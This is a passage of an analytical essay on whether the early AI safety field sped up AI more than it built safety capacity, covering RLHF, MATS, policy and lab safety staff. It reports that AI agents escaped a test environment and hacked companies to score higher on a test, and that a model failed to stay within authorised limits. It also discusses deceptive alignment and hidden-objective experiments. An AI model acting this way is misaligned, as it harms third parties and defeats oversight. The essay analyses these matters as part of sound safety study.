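The evidence suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT noticeably better and easier to build, but a careful team could have made a similar product without it. Habryka's estimate that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's effect therefore looks too high, though Christiano's comparison of RLHF with ordinary imitation probably understates the difference.

### Would someone else have done it soon?

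Even if ChatGPT did need RLHF, the early field is responsible only for the extra time someone else would have taken to develop it. Habryka noted that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, so competitors had even longer to try. DeepMind trained its chatbot Sparrow with a similar method in 2022, but Irving worked there by then, so it was not an independent case either.

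Christiano thought Schulman would have done the RLHF work otherwise. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had led development of the algorithm OpenAI used for RLHF. He told Patel that he moved his team to language models after GPT-3, which supports Christiano's account. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away from the work if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

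*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the general form of this defence. It argues that a profitable idea can go unused for years, because markets become efficient only when enough informed people compete. Few researchers worked at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure. Habryka remembered Christiano arguing before ChatGPT that RLHF was unlikely to be a commercial bottleneck, because otherwise profit-seeking researchers would already have been working on it. Habryka warned that his memory might be wrong. Conjecture's point is a good reply to that argument, and RLHF's later success shows that those researchers had missed something valuable. But once ChatGPT or a similar product had revealed its value, they would have had a strong incentive to catch up.

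Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound, because progress is roughly exponential for a while. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replied that if progress really is exponential, compounding doesn't change how much sooner AI reaches a given level. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 1%. The resulting gap in capability grows over time, but AI still reaches any later level about five days sooner, whether the discovery came in 2018 or 2028.

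Another commenter suggested that the argument might hold if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as AI improves, for instance because AI helps with AI research. In a simple model where the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 1% gain shortens the remaining time by about 1%, which is 36 days if ten years are left and seven days if two years are left. Early work would then remove more time than it first seemed to. Conjecture did not show that progress follows this pattern, and the "small" early gain in its graph was large enough to remove at least a third of the time left.

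Conjecture's remaining objection, that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher excuses one, is close to Ngo's point about groups. Whether others would have done the work also affects how much good it did. If they would have developed RLHF a year later, most of its benefits for safety research would have come a year later too. One critic in Christiano's thread concluded that his work had therefore made no difference. Christiano replied that most research makes a difference by getting something done sooner or in a better way. That is fair, but by the same reasoning, any harm from speeding up AI counts even if others would have developed RLHF later.

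### What the years since 2023 suggest

The investment boom that followed was much larger than $10 billion, but most of that money would probably have come later without ChatGPT. Christiano suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long. If it brought forward a boom worth $100 billion a year by five weeks, the extra investment would be about $10 billion, rising to nearly $30 billion for 15 weeks.

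OpenAI released GPT-4 about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Schulman told Patel that GPT-4 had finished its main training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Christiano expected the public to discover, by GPT-4's release at the latest, how good language models had become. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks at most, and powerful AI by less, since chips and algorithms were improving anyway. That makes the top of Habryka's range look too high. The 15-week limit is less firm for RLHF, because OpenAI also used it on GPT-4. Without RLHF, GPT-4 might have been less reliable and impressed fewer people, so the boom could have started even later.

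RLHF did become more important, as Christiano had predicted. By May 2024 the latest GPT-4 was rated about 100 points above the original on a scale based on head-to-head comparisons, which means it would win about 64% of comparisons between the two. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the stage that includes supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It is hard to dismiss a method as secondary when it improves a model this much without new pre-training, even if it was secondary in January 2023.

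Supervised training remained important too. Willison (2025) reports in *2nd May 2025* that the process OpenAI described that year still began with it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* calls supervised training "extremely powerful" and notes that many specialised models use nothing else. The lecture also mentions newer methods that apply reinforcement learning to mathematics and code, where a computer can often check the answer without a person. OpenAI's early work on RLHF may have made these methods easier to develop by showing that reinforcement learning could work on large language models. Neither Christiano nor Habryka counted this in 2023, so both may have underestimated the long-term effect.

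The early RLHF work as a whole seems to have sped AI up by between one week and two months, much less than the one to four years by which the early field and the labs it influenced may have sped it up altogether. Christiano thought the stronger case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models in the first place, and the history of GPT-3 supports this view.

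## What safety capacity did the early field add?

By 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, and several governments had set up institutes to test AI models. The early field can take credit only for the capacity that would otherwise be missing or would have come later. Companies and governments had their own reasons to pay for some of this capacity, so more of it would have existed anyway in some areas than in others.

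### Where the researchers came from

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 full-time jobs in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. His September 2025 count was about 600 and 500, respectively. He found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year since 2010, slowly at first and much faster after 2020.

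Both counts are rough. For the second, McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. He listed Apart Research twice, with ten staff in one row and 40 in another. A researcher at a Berkeley centre told him it had about 18 technical staff, not ten, and that many academics do safety work without using the label. A member of a Cambridge centre thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the relevant risks. Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS, estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time jobs, which suggests that McAleese missed more people than he wrongly included.

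More than three-quarters of the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list work at organisations that started after 2020. Early field-building could have led to those jobs only indirectly, by recruiting the founders, persuading the donors or supplying the ideas. The best evidence of this is a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey, which Asya Bergal describes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

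The foundation asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. It did not give them a list to choose from. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding. These were some of the common answers:

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
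| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |

Bergal admits several weaknesses in the survey. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the programmes themselves. Respondents were describing their own motives, and knowing who was asking may have made them think of the foundation's grantees. Their answers also mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022. Nearly everyone in the sample had entered the field or was close to entering it. The survey therefore can't show how many students joined the same groups but went into other careers, or how many respondents would have entered safety work anyway.

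Bergal also collected career stories, which she says she chose partly because they supported her case. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants for AI governance, thinks friends at Oxford made her take AI safety seriously about six months sooner. Her colleague Julian Hazell says he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. So early field-building brought in some people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere and sped up others who would have joined anyway.

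A delay can still make a large difference in a growing field. Nobody knows how long technical safety research would have been delayed without the early field. If it had followed the same growth curve, at 21% a year, but five years late, it would have had about 240 full-time staff in 2025 instead of 620. With a two-year delay, it would have had about 420. These figures probably overstate the loss from each delay, because a field that started later could have grown faster once AI was a large industry with plenty of money and public interest.

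### What MATS alumni do now

MATS began in late 2021, so it is an indirect product of the early field. Kidd read LessWrong at school and later ran an effective altruism group at his university, and Coefficient Giving helps fund the programme. According to MATS, more than 527 researchers have been through it, and 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count of more than 600 people from nine fellowships including MATS, also found that about 80% were still in AI safety. The person who compiled it called the result preliminary and later admitted judging by eye who counted.

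The programme's most recent detailed analysis uses a survey from the third quarter of 2025, which 123 alumni answered. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. The written summary puts between 50% and somewhat over 80% of each cohort at AI safety organisations, but the table gives 83% to 100%. The table also puts about four in five of the alumni it covers at frontier labs, which is possible only if most of them counted a lab as a safety organisation. The survey therefore shows that most respondents still work on safety, but not how many do so at frontier labs. That number matters to critics such as Ellen, who thinks safety jobs at the labs do harm.

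Even a reliable figure for where alumni work would not show what MATS changed. It received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. Anyone selected from that many applicants would probably have done well elsewhere. Kidd says the programme aims more to help people who are already interested progress faster than to persuade new ones. He thinks that without it, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Some would succeed, but more slowly.

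A better test would be to choose at random among equally qualified applicants and compare those accepted with those turned away a year or so later. Kidd has discussed the case for such a trial. He also warns that the most important outcome, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed directly in the near term, and that easier measures such as publications may be "highly misleading".

### Teams and money

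The early field has a strong claim to credit for the independent groups that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. McAleese lists 31 technical staff at METR and 19 at Apollo Research. METR grew out of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. The field's influence on Apollo goes back to 2015, when someone gave its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. In 2022 he began safety research on the side with a grant from a fund close to effective altruism. He then paused his doctorate to join MATS, where he decided that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to hide different aims. He thought nobody was testing for it, so he started Apollo with money from donors who worried about AI risk.

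*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* quotes an alumnus who wrote that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". This is a founder's own account, and founders may underrate the other routes they could have taken. But Hobbhahn's account names the book, the grant and the programme that helped him, and all three came from the early field or its successors. Without the field, software companies would probably still have paid for tests of whether models were reliable, but it is harder to think of a customer who would have paid for tests of deliberate deception in 2023.

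Safety teams inside the labs are harder to credit to the early field. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Anyone who credits the field with Anthropic's 40 must also hold it responsible for whatever the company did to speed up AI. If other companies would have built similar models by now without the field, they might have had safety teams too, though probably smaller ones.

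The field also redirected money. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025, has 11 staff, about a third of the organization's AI grantmakers. The money pays for support that a university department might struggle to offer a beginner. According to MATS, each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing and an office for 12 weeks of research. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone come to more than $3 million. Dustin Moskovitz would presumably have given away much of his fortune anyway, but without the early field he would have had little reason to spend it on building AI safety capacity.

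Far more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In 2026, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated the pledge at roughly $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving has granted in its history. It is too early to count this as safety capacity, because the sum depends on Anthropic's share price, the founders have yet to give most of it away, and much may go to global health or animal welfare. The money also comes from selling the kind of AI that critics accuse the field of speeding up.

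### Would companies have developed the ideas anyway?

Research output grew even faster than the number of researchers. McAleese cites a finding that new alignment papers and posts rose from fewer than 20 a year in 2017 to more than 400 a year in 2022, though forum posts grew much faster than papers. Many of the ideas in them probably led nowhere, so the few that labs and governments now use are more useful to examine.

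One kind of safety capacity is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. In 2026 a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that companies would have paid for this anyway, because customers don't want a black box. He could not name a breakthrough from the safety organisations, and thought any company trying to make a reliable product would do much of their work itself. He also admitted he knew little about the field.

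One participant replied with a quick count of how often other researchers had cited each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the most citations, followed by OpenAI, with other companies far behind. All these companies have customers, so customer demand alone can't explain the differences. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both have roots in the early field, which fits the idea that concern about catastrophe drove the research. But the evidence is thin, because the participant called the search "dumb" and it undercounted Anthropic's papers. A company with a large research staff will also publish more on most subjects.

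The forum debate then turned to whether interpretability works. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The sceptic suspected that the successful teams had simply searched the training documents for a suspicious file. Another participant pointed out that the teams allowed to use an interpretability tool, the sparse autoencoder, had used it. The sceptic accepted this but still found the test artificial because the researchers had planted the problem.

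A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so looking at units one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a much larger set of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and many have one recognisable meaning. A team that included MATS fellows published an influential paper on the method in September 2023, and Anthropic published closely related work a few weeks later. The fellows may therefore have brought the discovery forward by only weeks, but Anthropic's team also had roots in the early field. Ngo's argument about groups applies to this benefit too, because each team was replaceable, but mainly by another team with similar motives.

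People outside the field also wanted to explain AI decisions. DARPA, the American defence research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in the 2010s because soldiers and analysts needed to know when to trust a machine. Banks and hospitals have similar needs, so tools to explain why a model rejected a loan or misread a scan would have existed without the early field. Searching a model for aims it might be hiding has less immediate commercial value, and without the field this work would probably have started years later or on a smaller scale.

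Scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check) would have lost less without the early field. A company whose model writes more code than its engineers can read has an obvious reason to want it. Christiano and others were developing ideas such as debate years before any company had this problem, but their head start helped less than it seems because there was little to test until models became much more capable.

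Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Companies have the least commercial reason to develop them, because a bad result can delay a product and a good one adds little to sales. Governments would have wanted tests for weapons and hacking as soon as models became good enough, but to develop a test for deception by the model itself, someone first has to take seriously the idea that a model might deceive people on purpose. Hobbhahn still saw a gap in deception testing in early 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous. This suggests that companies would have been slow to fill the gap, though it also means the early field had talked about deception for two decades without producing such a test.

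Some of the early ideas have held up better than others. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 podcast interview with Kidd, the host said it was amazing how well safety theorists had anticipated deceptive behaviour before they had any systems to study. Kidd replied that language models had turned out to understand human values better than expected. Both men have an interest in the field's reputation, because Kidd runs MATS and the host has donated to it and accepted its sponsorship. Even so, a partly correct forecast could save later researchers time by helping them work out what to look for, though a wrong one could waste their time, as the early work on idealised agents may have done to some extent.

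### Policy attention

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That November the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute. The United States set up its own institute, and the European Union created an AI Office.

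New laws followed. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The early field's part in the 2023 statement is fairly easy to trace. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, and the early field had argued for two decades that AI could cause human extinction. But Hinton, the most famous signatory, said recent language models had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people. He left Google the month the statement came out and would almost certainly have spoken out on his own.

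The forum sceptic went further, arguing that films such as *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had long ago spread the idea of dangerous AI, and that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings once they saw what language models could do. Some warnings probably would have come anyway, but the films also made the danger easy to dismiss as science fiction. Getting the heads of rival companies to sign a one-sentence statement within six months of ChatGPT's launch required organisers who already had the contacts and the argument. Without the early field, a similar statement might have come a year or more later, and perhaps without the company heads. If the field also made ChatGPT arrive sooner, part of the time gained only makes up for that.

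The early field contributed more to the staffing of Britain's institute than to its creation. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, led early alignment work on language models at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Dafoe's programme at Oxford. Joseph Bloom, who leads its work on model transparency, is an alumnus of MATS. The institute has 50 technical and 25 policy staff according to McAleese's 2025 list, which makes it one of the largest employers in the field. When the British government decided in 2023 to hire experts on loss of control over AI, it could find them quickly because the early field had been training them for years.

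The decision to set it up had several causes. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, shortly before the extinction statement. He also had an ordinary political motive, since he wanted Britain to lead on a technology that was in the news every day. Britain would probably have created some public body for AI within a year or two anyway, but it would have been more concerned with fraud, bias and jobs. The sceptic pointed out that Australia's government mostly emphasised deepfake pornography and threats to jobs in its statements about its planned AI safety institute. Even there, he thought an advocacy group, Good Ancestors, had probably contributed in some way.

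Governments can also lose interest. In 2025 Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. McAleese could find only about ten policy staff at the American centre that year. Laws are harder to undo, but the early field's contribution to them varies too. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and modelled much of it on ordinary product-safety law. Most of it would have existed even if nobody had feared superintelligence. The field can claim more credit for the duties on general-purpose models, which legislators added later, after lobbying by groups including the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Jaan Tallinn helped to found.

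## What are safety-minded staff at frontier labs worth?

McAleese's 2025 list has 85 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and other people there work on security, policy and the rules for releasing models. People who share the early field's fears disagree about whether these jobs count in the field's favor or against it. The public record suggests that safety-minded staff can shape what a lab does once an accident or outside pressure has made its leaders willing to act. There is much less evidence that they can get a lab to fall behind its rivals for the sake of safety.

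### What staff can do from inside

The careers charity 80,000 Hours covers most of the arguments on both sides in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, rewritten August 2024). Employees can study the newest models before outsiders see them, often with more computing power and better-informed colleagues than they would have elsewhere. Early access matters because a two-year-old model may be unable to deceive its users in the ways a new one can.

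Staff also write the rules for training and releasing models. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which set out the safeguards it would need before building more dangerous models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind introduced similar frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy influenced the other two. If so, a few people at one company changed the formal rules at three. But the British government asked the labs to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so the other two had another reason to adopt one.

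Safety-minded people can even influence a lab by turning down its job offers. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He calls the practice only "X", which makes the claim hard to check. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want. He also considers Anthropic's own standards "still woefully inadequate", so copying them would make other companies only somewhat safer.

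Employees can warn outsiders about things only they have seen. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, an influential report on where AI may be heading. The charity also says current OpenAI staff won clarifications and commitments from the company after objecting to its political activities. It thinks such influence "may disappear soon". One reason to agree is that a threat to resign will worry managers less if AI systems can do more of the research.

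Finally, staff can make it normal for lab leaders to talk about catastrophe. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that this talk is not a publicity stunt, because the concerns are decades old (openparliament.ca). He thought the chief executives deserved praise for admitting the danger, even if they sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

Forum commenters have argued over whether the public would have heard this without insiders. One thought that without them, people at Nvidia, Google Brain and Meta would be assuring everyone that the risk isn't real. Another replied that famous scientists already knew the arguments and took them seriously once the models impressed them. Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind fits the second view, but the reaction of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, fits the first. He had seen the same progress, yet in July 2026 he still complained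 that his rivals' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### How their work could backfire

Most jobs at a frontier lab, from training models to selling them, help it build more powerful AI sooner. The charity 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. Safety jobs are different, but people can drift out of them. The charity has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety roles.

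Safety staff can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. A lab with a respected safety team can more easily hire idealistic engineers and reassure investors and officials. Remmelt Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that the safety jobs on its website included IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. The charity removed one of the jobs he had flagged, but nine months later he found that little else had changed. Someone who trusted the list could have joined a lab to reduce AI risk and ended up improving its products.

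Pay can also bias people's judgement. Labs pay their staff partly in shares, which may lose value if the company delays a model. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced online in late 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, one reader objected to his taking shares. The reader argued that anyone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee answered that they had never noticed their shares affecting what they argued for inside the company, but another reader pointed out that people can be swayed without noticing.

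The employee thought that their social circle and a secure, high-status job put far more pressure on their judgement than the shares did. If so, paying safety staff in cash would solve only part of the problem. The sums are also growing. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

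Secrecy can limit the benefit even when the work goes well. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a researcher who makes an important discovery about alignment may have signed an agreement not to share it outside the company.

### Should a worried researcher take the job?

80,000 Hours answers that "it's complicated", but recommends some safety, security and governance roles to people who understand the risks, can resist social pressure and could afford to quit. Koehler and 80,000 Hours (2024) announced a new version of the guide and said that events since 2023 had made them more concerned about such jobs.

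The charity rejects the excuse that someone else would do harmful work anyway. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so the runner-up would probably do it less well. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that skilled people are scarce. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher deserves credit only for the difference between their work and the runner-up's.

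Carlsmith accepted much of the case against the labs but joined Anthropic anyway. He thinks there is at least a one-in-ten chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He sees only one defensible reason to try, which is that somebody else might otherwise do it. He took the job to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave, because he thought the work suited his background. He admitted that this might do little about the worst danger, which may come from models that don't follow the document.

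Carlsmith guessed that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it can share safety research, show other companies better practices and support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he noted that a fair comparison must include what the company's staff would be doing elsewhere. He also thought that a job could be worth doing at a company that did net harm. That seems right, since someone who stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model does good even if the company should never have trained it. But Carlsmith was deciding whether to join a race that had already begun, so his reasons do little to justify helping to start it.

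A critic told Ellen that if researchers can't make such complex systems safe, as Ellen claims, their work at the labs is useless but not harmful. Ellen agreed with that point but said safety teams cause harm by doing more to make a company look safe than to make it safe. In his account, officials and the public then let the company build larger models when they might otherwise have restrained it.

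The critic doubted that investors or regulators can tell a strong safety team from a mediocre one. If they can't, one more good researcher hardly changes the company's image. That is a fair point about a single researcher, but a safety team as a whole may still improve the company's image, since officials can easily see whether a company has one. The critic also suggested that a team looking for dangerous abilities could alarm outsiders by finding them. Imperfect methods of control might also work long enough to get useful safety research out of the AI systems themselves.

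In another exchange, a commenter told Ellen that engineers would take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who worried about it, and that only employees can blow the whistle. Ellen called whistleblowing the crux. He would keep some hope that safety researchers at the labs did more good than harm if some employees exposed bad engineering practices, but if none did, he couldn't see when they would ever resist.

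### Promises that staff could not enforce

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, alleging that he had been dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, and he soon returned and replaced the board. A frontier lab's staff can therefore have great power over it. But OpenAI's employees used that power to defeat a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and safety researchers were only a small part of the workforce.

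OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people, but the team reportedly did not get it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI dissolved the team. No law or competitor had required the promise, so the company probably would not have made it without people who cared about alignment, but those people could not make the company keep it.

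Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Former employees' silence before then is poor evidence that they had seen nothing wrong. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, which suggests that outsiders could enforce a standard that employees could not.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even though it had the most safety staff of the three labs and its founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

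Competition explains this change well. A company that pauses alone loses customers and may achieve little if the others carry on. Some safety-minded employees may have agreed with that reasoning, so the change doesn't show that managers overruled them. The change still weakens the 2023 policy as an example of influence, because the company withdrew the pledge before keeping it required much sacrifice. A few months earlier, Carlsmith had written that he was wary of any case for working at Anthropic that relied on the company accepting crippling commercial costs.

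### What moved the labs in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, nearly all of them employees of leading AI companies, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate pause. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 533 signatories are from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Carlsmith and many safety researchers signed, but so did Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, engineers who train the models, a recruiter and an account executive.

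A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), a summer of such surprises had set off the push for a slowdown. The incident helps to explain the timing but not who signed. Almost half of the signatories came from Anthropic, although Google and Meta employ far more people and their staff had read the same news. On 4 June, before the break-ins, Anthropic had also called for a coordinated way to pause. This is fairly good evidence that a company's existing concern about AI affects how its staff react to an accident, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's safety staff persuaded their colleagues or the company had mostly hired people who were already worried.

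The letter is weaker evidence that staff can change what a company does. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the signatories were not defying their managers. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories had already written in the letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's retreat in February fits that explanation.

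Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training. Safety staff deserve little credit for the pause, because almost any company whose software had just broken into another firm would stop to investigate, if only for fear of lawsuits. Safety staff may have affected how long the pause lasted and what the company fixed, but the public can't tell. Governments can hold models back too. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found it had abilities similar to theirs.

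Safety staff have a better claim to credit for OpenAI's decision to shelve a release that autumn. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could not have acted on those results if no one had designed the tests. After the summer's break-ins, though, business customers would probably have demanded something similar, since few would want an agent on their systems that might attack someone else's.

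Outside evaluators are the best example of influence. In September, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Nolan (2026) describes the access as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same, and by November evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

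The labs were under plenty of outside pressure to promise something. Amodei said that AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that AI companies must slow down. In early September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had also called on the labs to agree on a framework for pacing their work, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. But neither the incident nor the letter obliged a lab to let outsiders watch it train models. Bank regulators already place supervisors inside banks, as Amodei notes, so a government might eventually have copied the idea, but probably later without people who had spent years thinking about how to check a lab's promises. Some of those people, however, worked at METR and not at a lab.

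The promise also required a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down would have. Evaluators who can only check and report can embarrass a company, but they can't stop a training run.

Ellen hoped that staff would blow the whistle on specific bad practices, and the result has been mixed. Days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July letter, resigned and said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as Prothom Alo reported. This was a public warning from an insider, but it described his colleagues' beliefs rather than specific bad practices.

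### Why nobody can put a number on one employee

One employee's effect on the risk of catastrophe could be written as

V = R − kD − A

R is how much their research, advice and warnings lower the probability of catastrophe, compared with what the runner-up for the job would have done. It should be net of any harm from making the company look safer than it is. D is the number of days by which they bring powerful AI closer, again compared with the runner-up, and k is the risk added by each lost day. A is how much they would have reduced risk in their best alternative job. If V is positive, the world is safer because they took the job.

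The closest thing to a published figure covers only part of D. 80,000 Hours quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021. One more person would increase the field by about 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a year of that person's work would bring powerful AI about an hour and a half closer.

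This calculation assumes that all researchers speed up AI equally, but the history of the labs suggests that their effects vary widely. Paul Christiano guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models sped up AI by a few days over four years. That is roughly a day a year, or about 16 times the calculation's figure. Amodei may have saved OpenAI months by pushing for GPT-3. If a few people account for most of the acceleration, an average is a poor guide to the effect of the next person a lab hires. The adviser thought the benefits to safety were much larger than 1/6,000 but put no number on them. 80,000 Hours was wary of the argument because people could use it to excuse unethical work.

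Another forum commenter estimated investment in AI at more than $600 billion a year and spending on AI safety at less than $0.2 billion, and concluded that any AI researcher who works on alignment at all is almost certainly doing more good than harm. On those figures, a safety job that costs $1 million a year adds at least 0.5% to safety spending and less than 0.0002% to investment in AI. But these are percentages of different things, and half a per cent more safety spending could be worth a great deal, or almost nothing if Ellen is right that researchers can't make these systems safe.

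A credible estimate of R would need records of what a lab planned before its safety staff objected and what it did afterwards, such as launch dates, policy drafts and meeting minutes. With enough of these, a researcher could compare decisions in which safety staff had a say with similar ones in which they didn't. But the labs hold most of the records and have an interest in publishing only the flattering ones. The researcher would also need to find out what the runners-up for safety jobs did instead, and how soon other teams would have made the same discoveries. Much the same evidence would help with D, by showing whether a discovery also helped the lab build better products. Records can't reveal k, because nobody can rerun history with an extra month to see how many catastrophes occur.

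Even with good records, it would be hard to estimate one employee's worth when staff act together. Suppose a lab would cancel a dangerous launch if 40 researchers threatened to resign, but not if 39 did. One researcher's threat makes no difference if 20 colleagues join in, but it stops the launch if exactly 39 do. The value of hiring that researcher depends on how many colleagues would be willing to leave, and they may not know whether they would until they have to decide.

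## How many researchers make up for a lost year?

On the simplest arithmetic, a few extra researchers can make up for a lost year. Suppose 400 people work on AI safety and powerful AI is ten years away, but it then arrives a year early. The field loses 400 researcher-years of safety work. Another 44 people working for the remaining nine years would replace almost all of that. The early field probably recruited many times that number, so on this arithmetic it could have sped AI up by several years and still left the world better prepared.

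But this arithmetic is only right if every researcher-year is equally useful. Replacing a year takes hundreds of extra researchers if they mostly repeat each other's work, and adding researchers may never be enough if the steps have to be done in order.

### The buying-time rule

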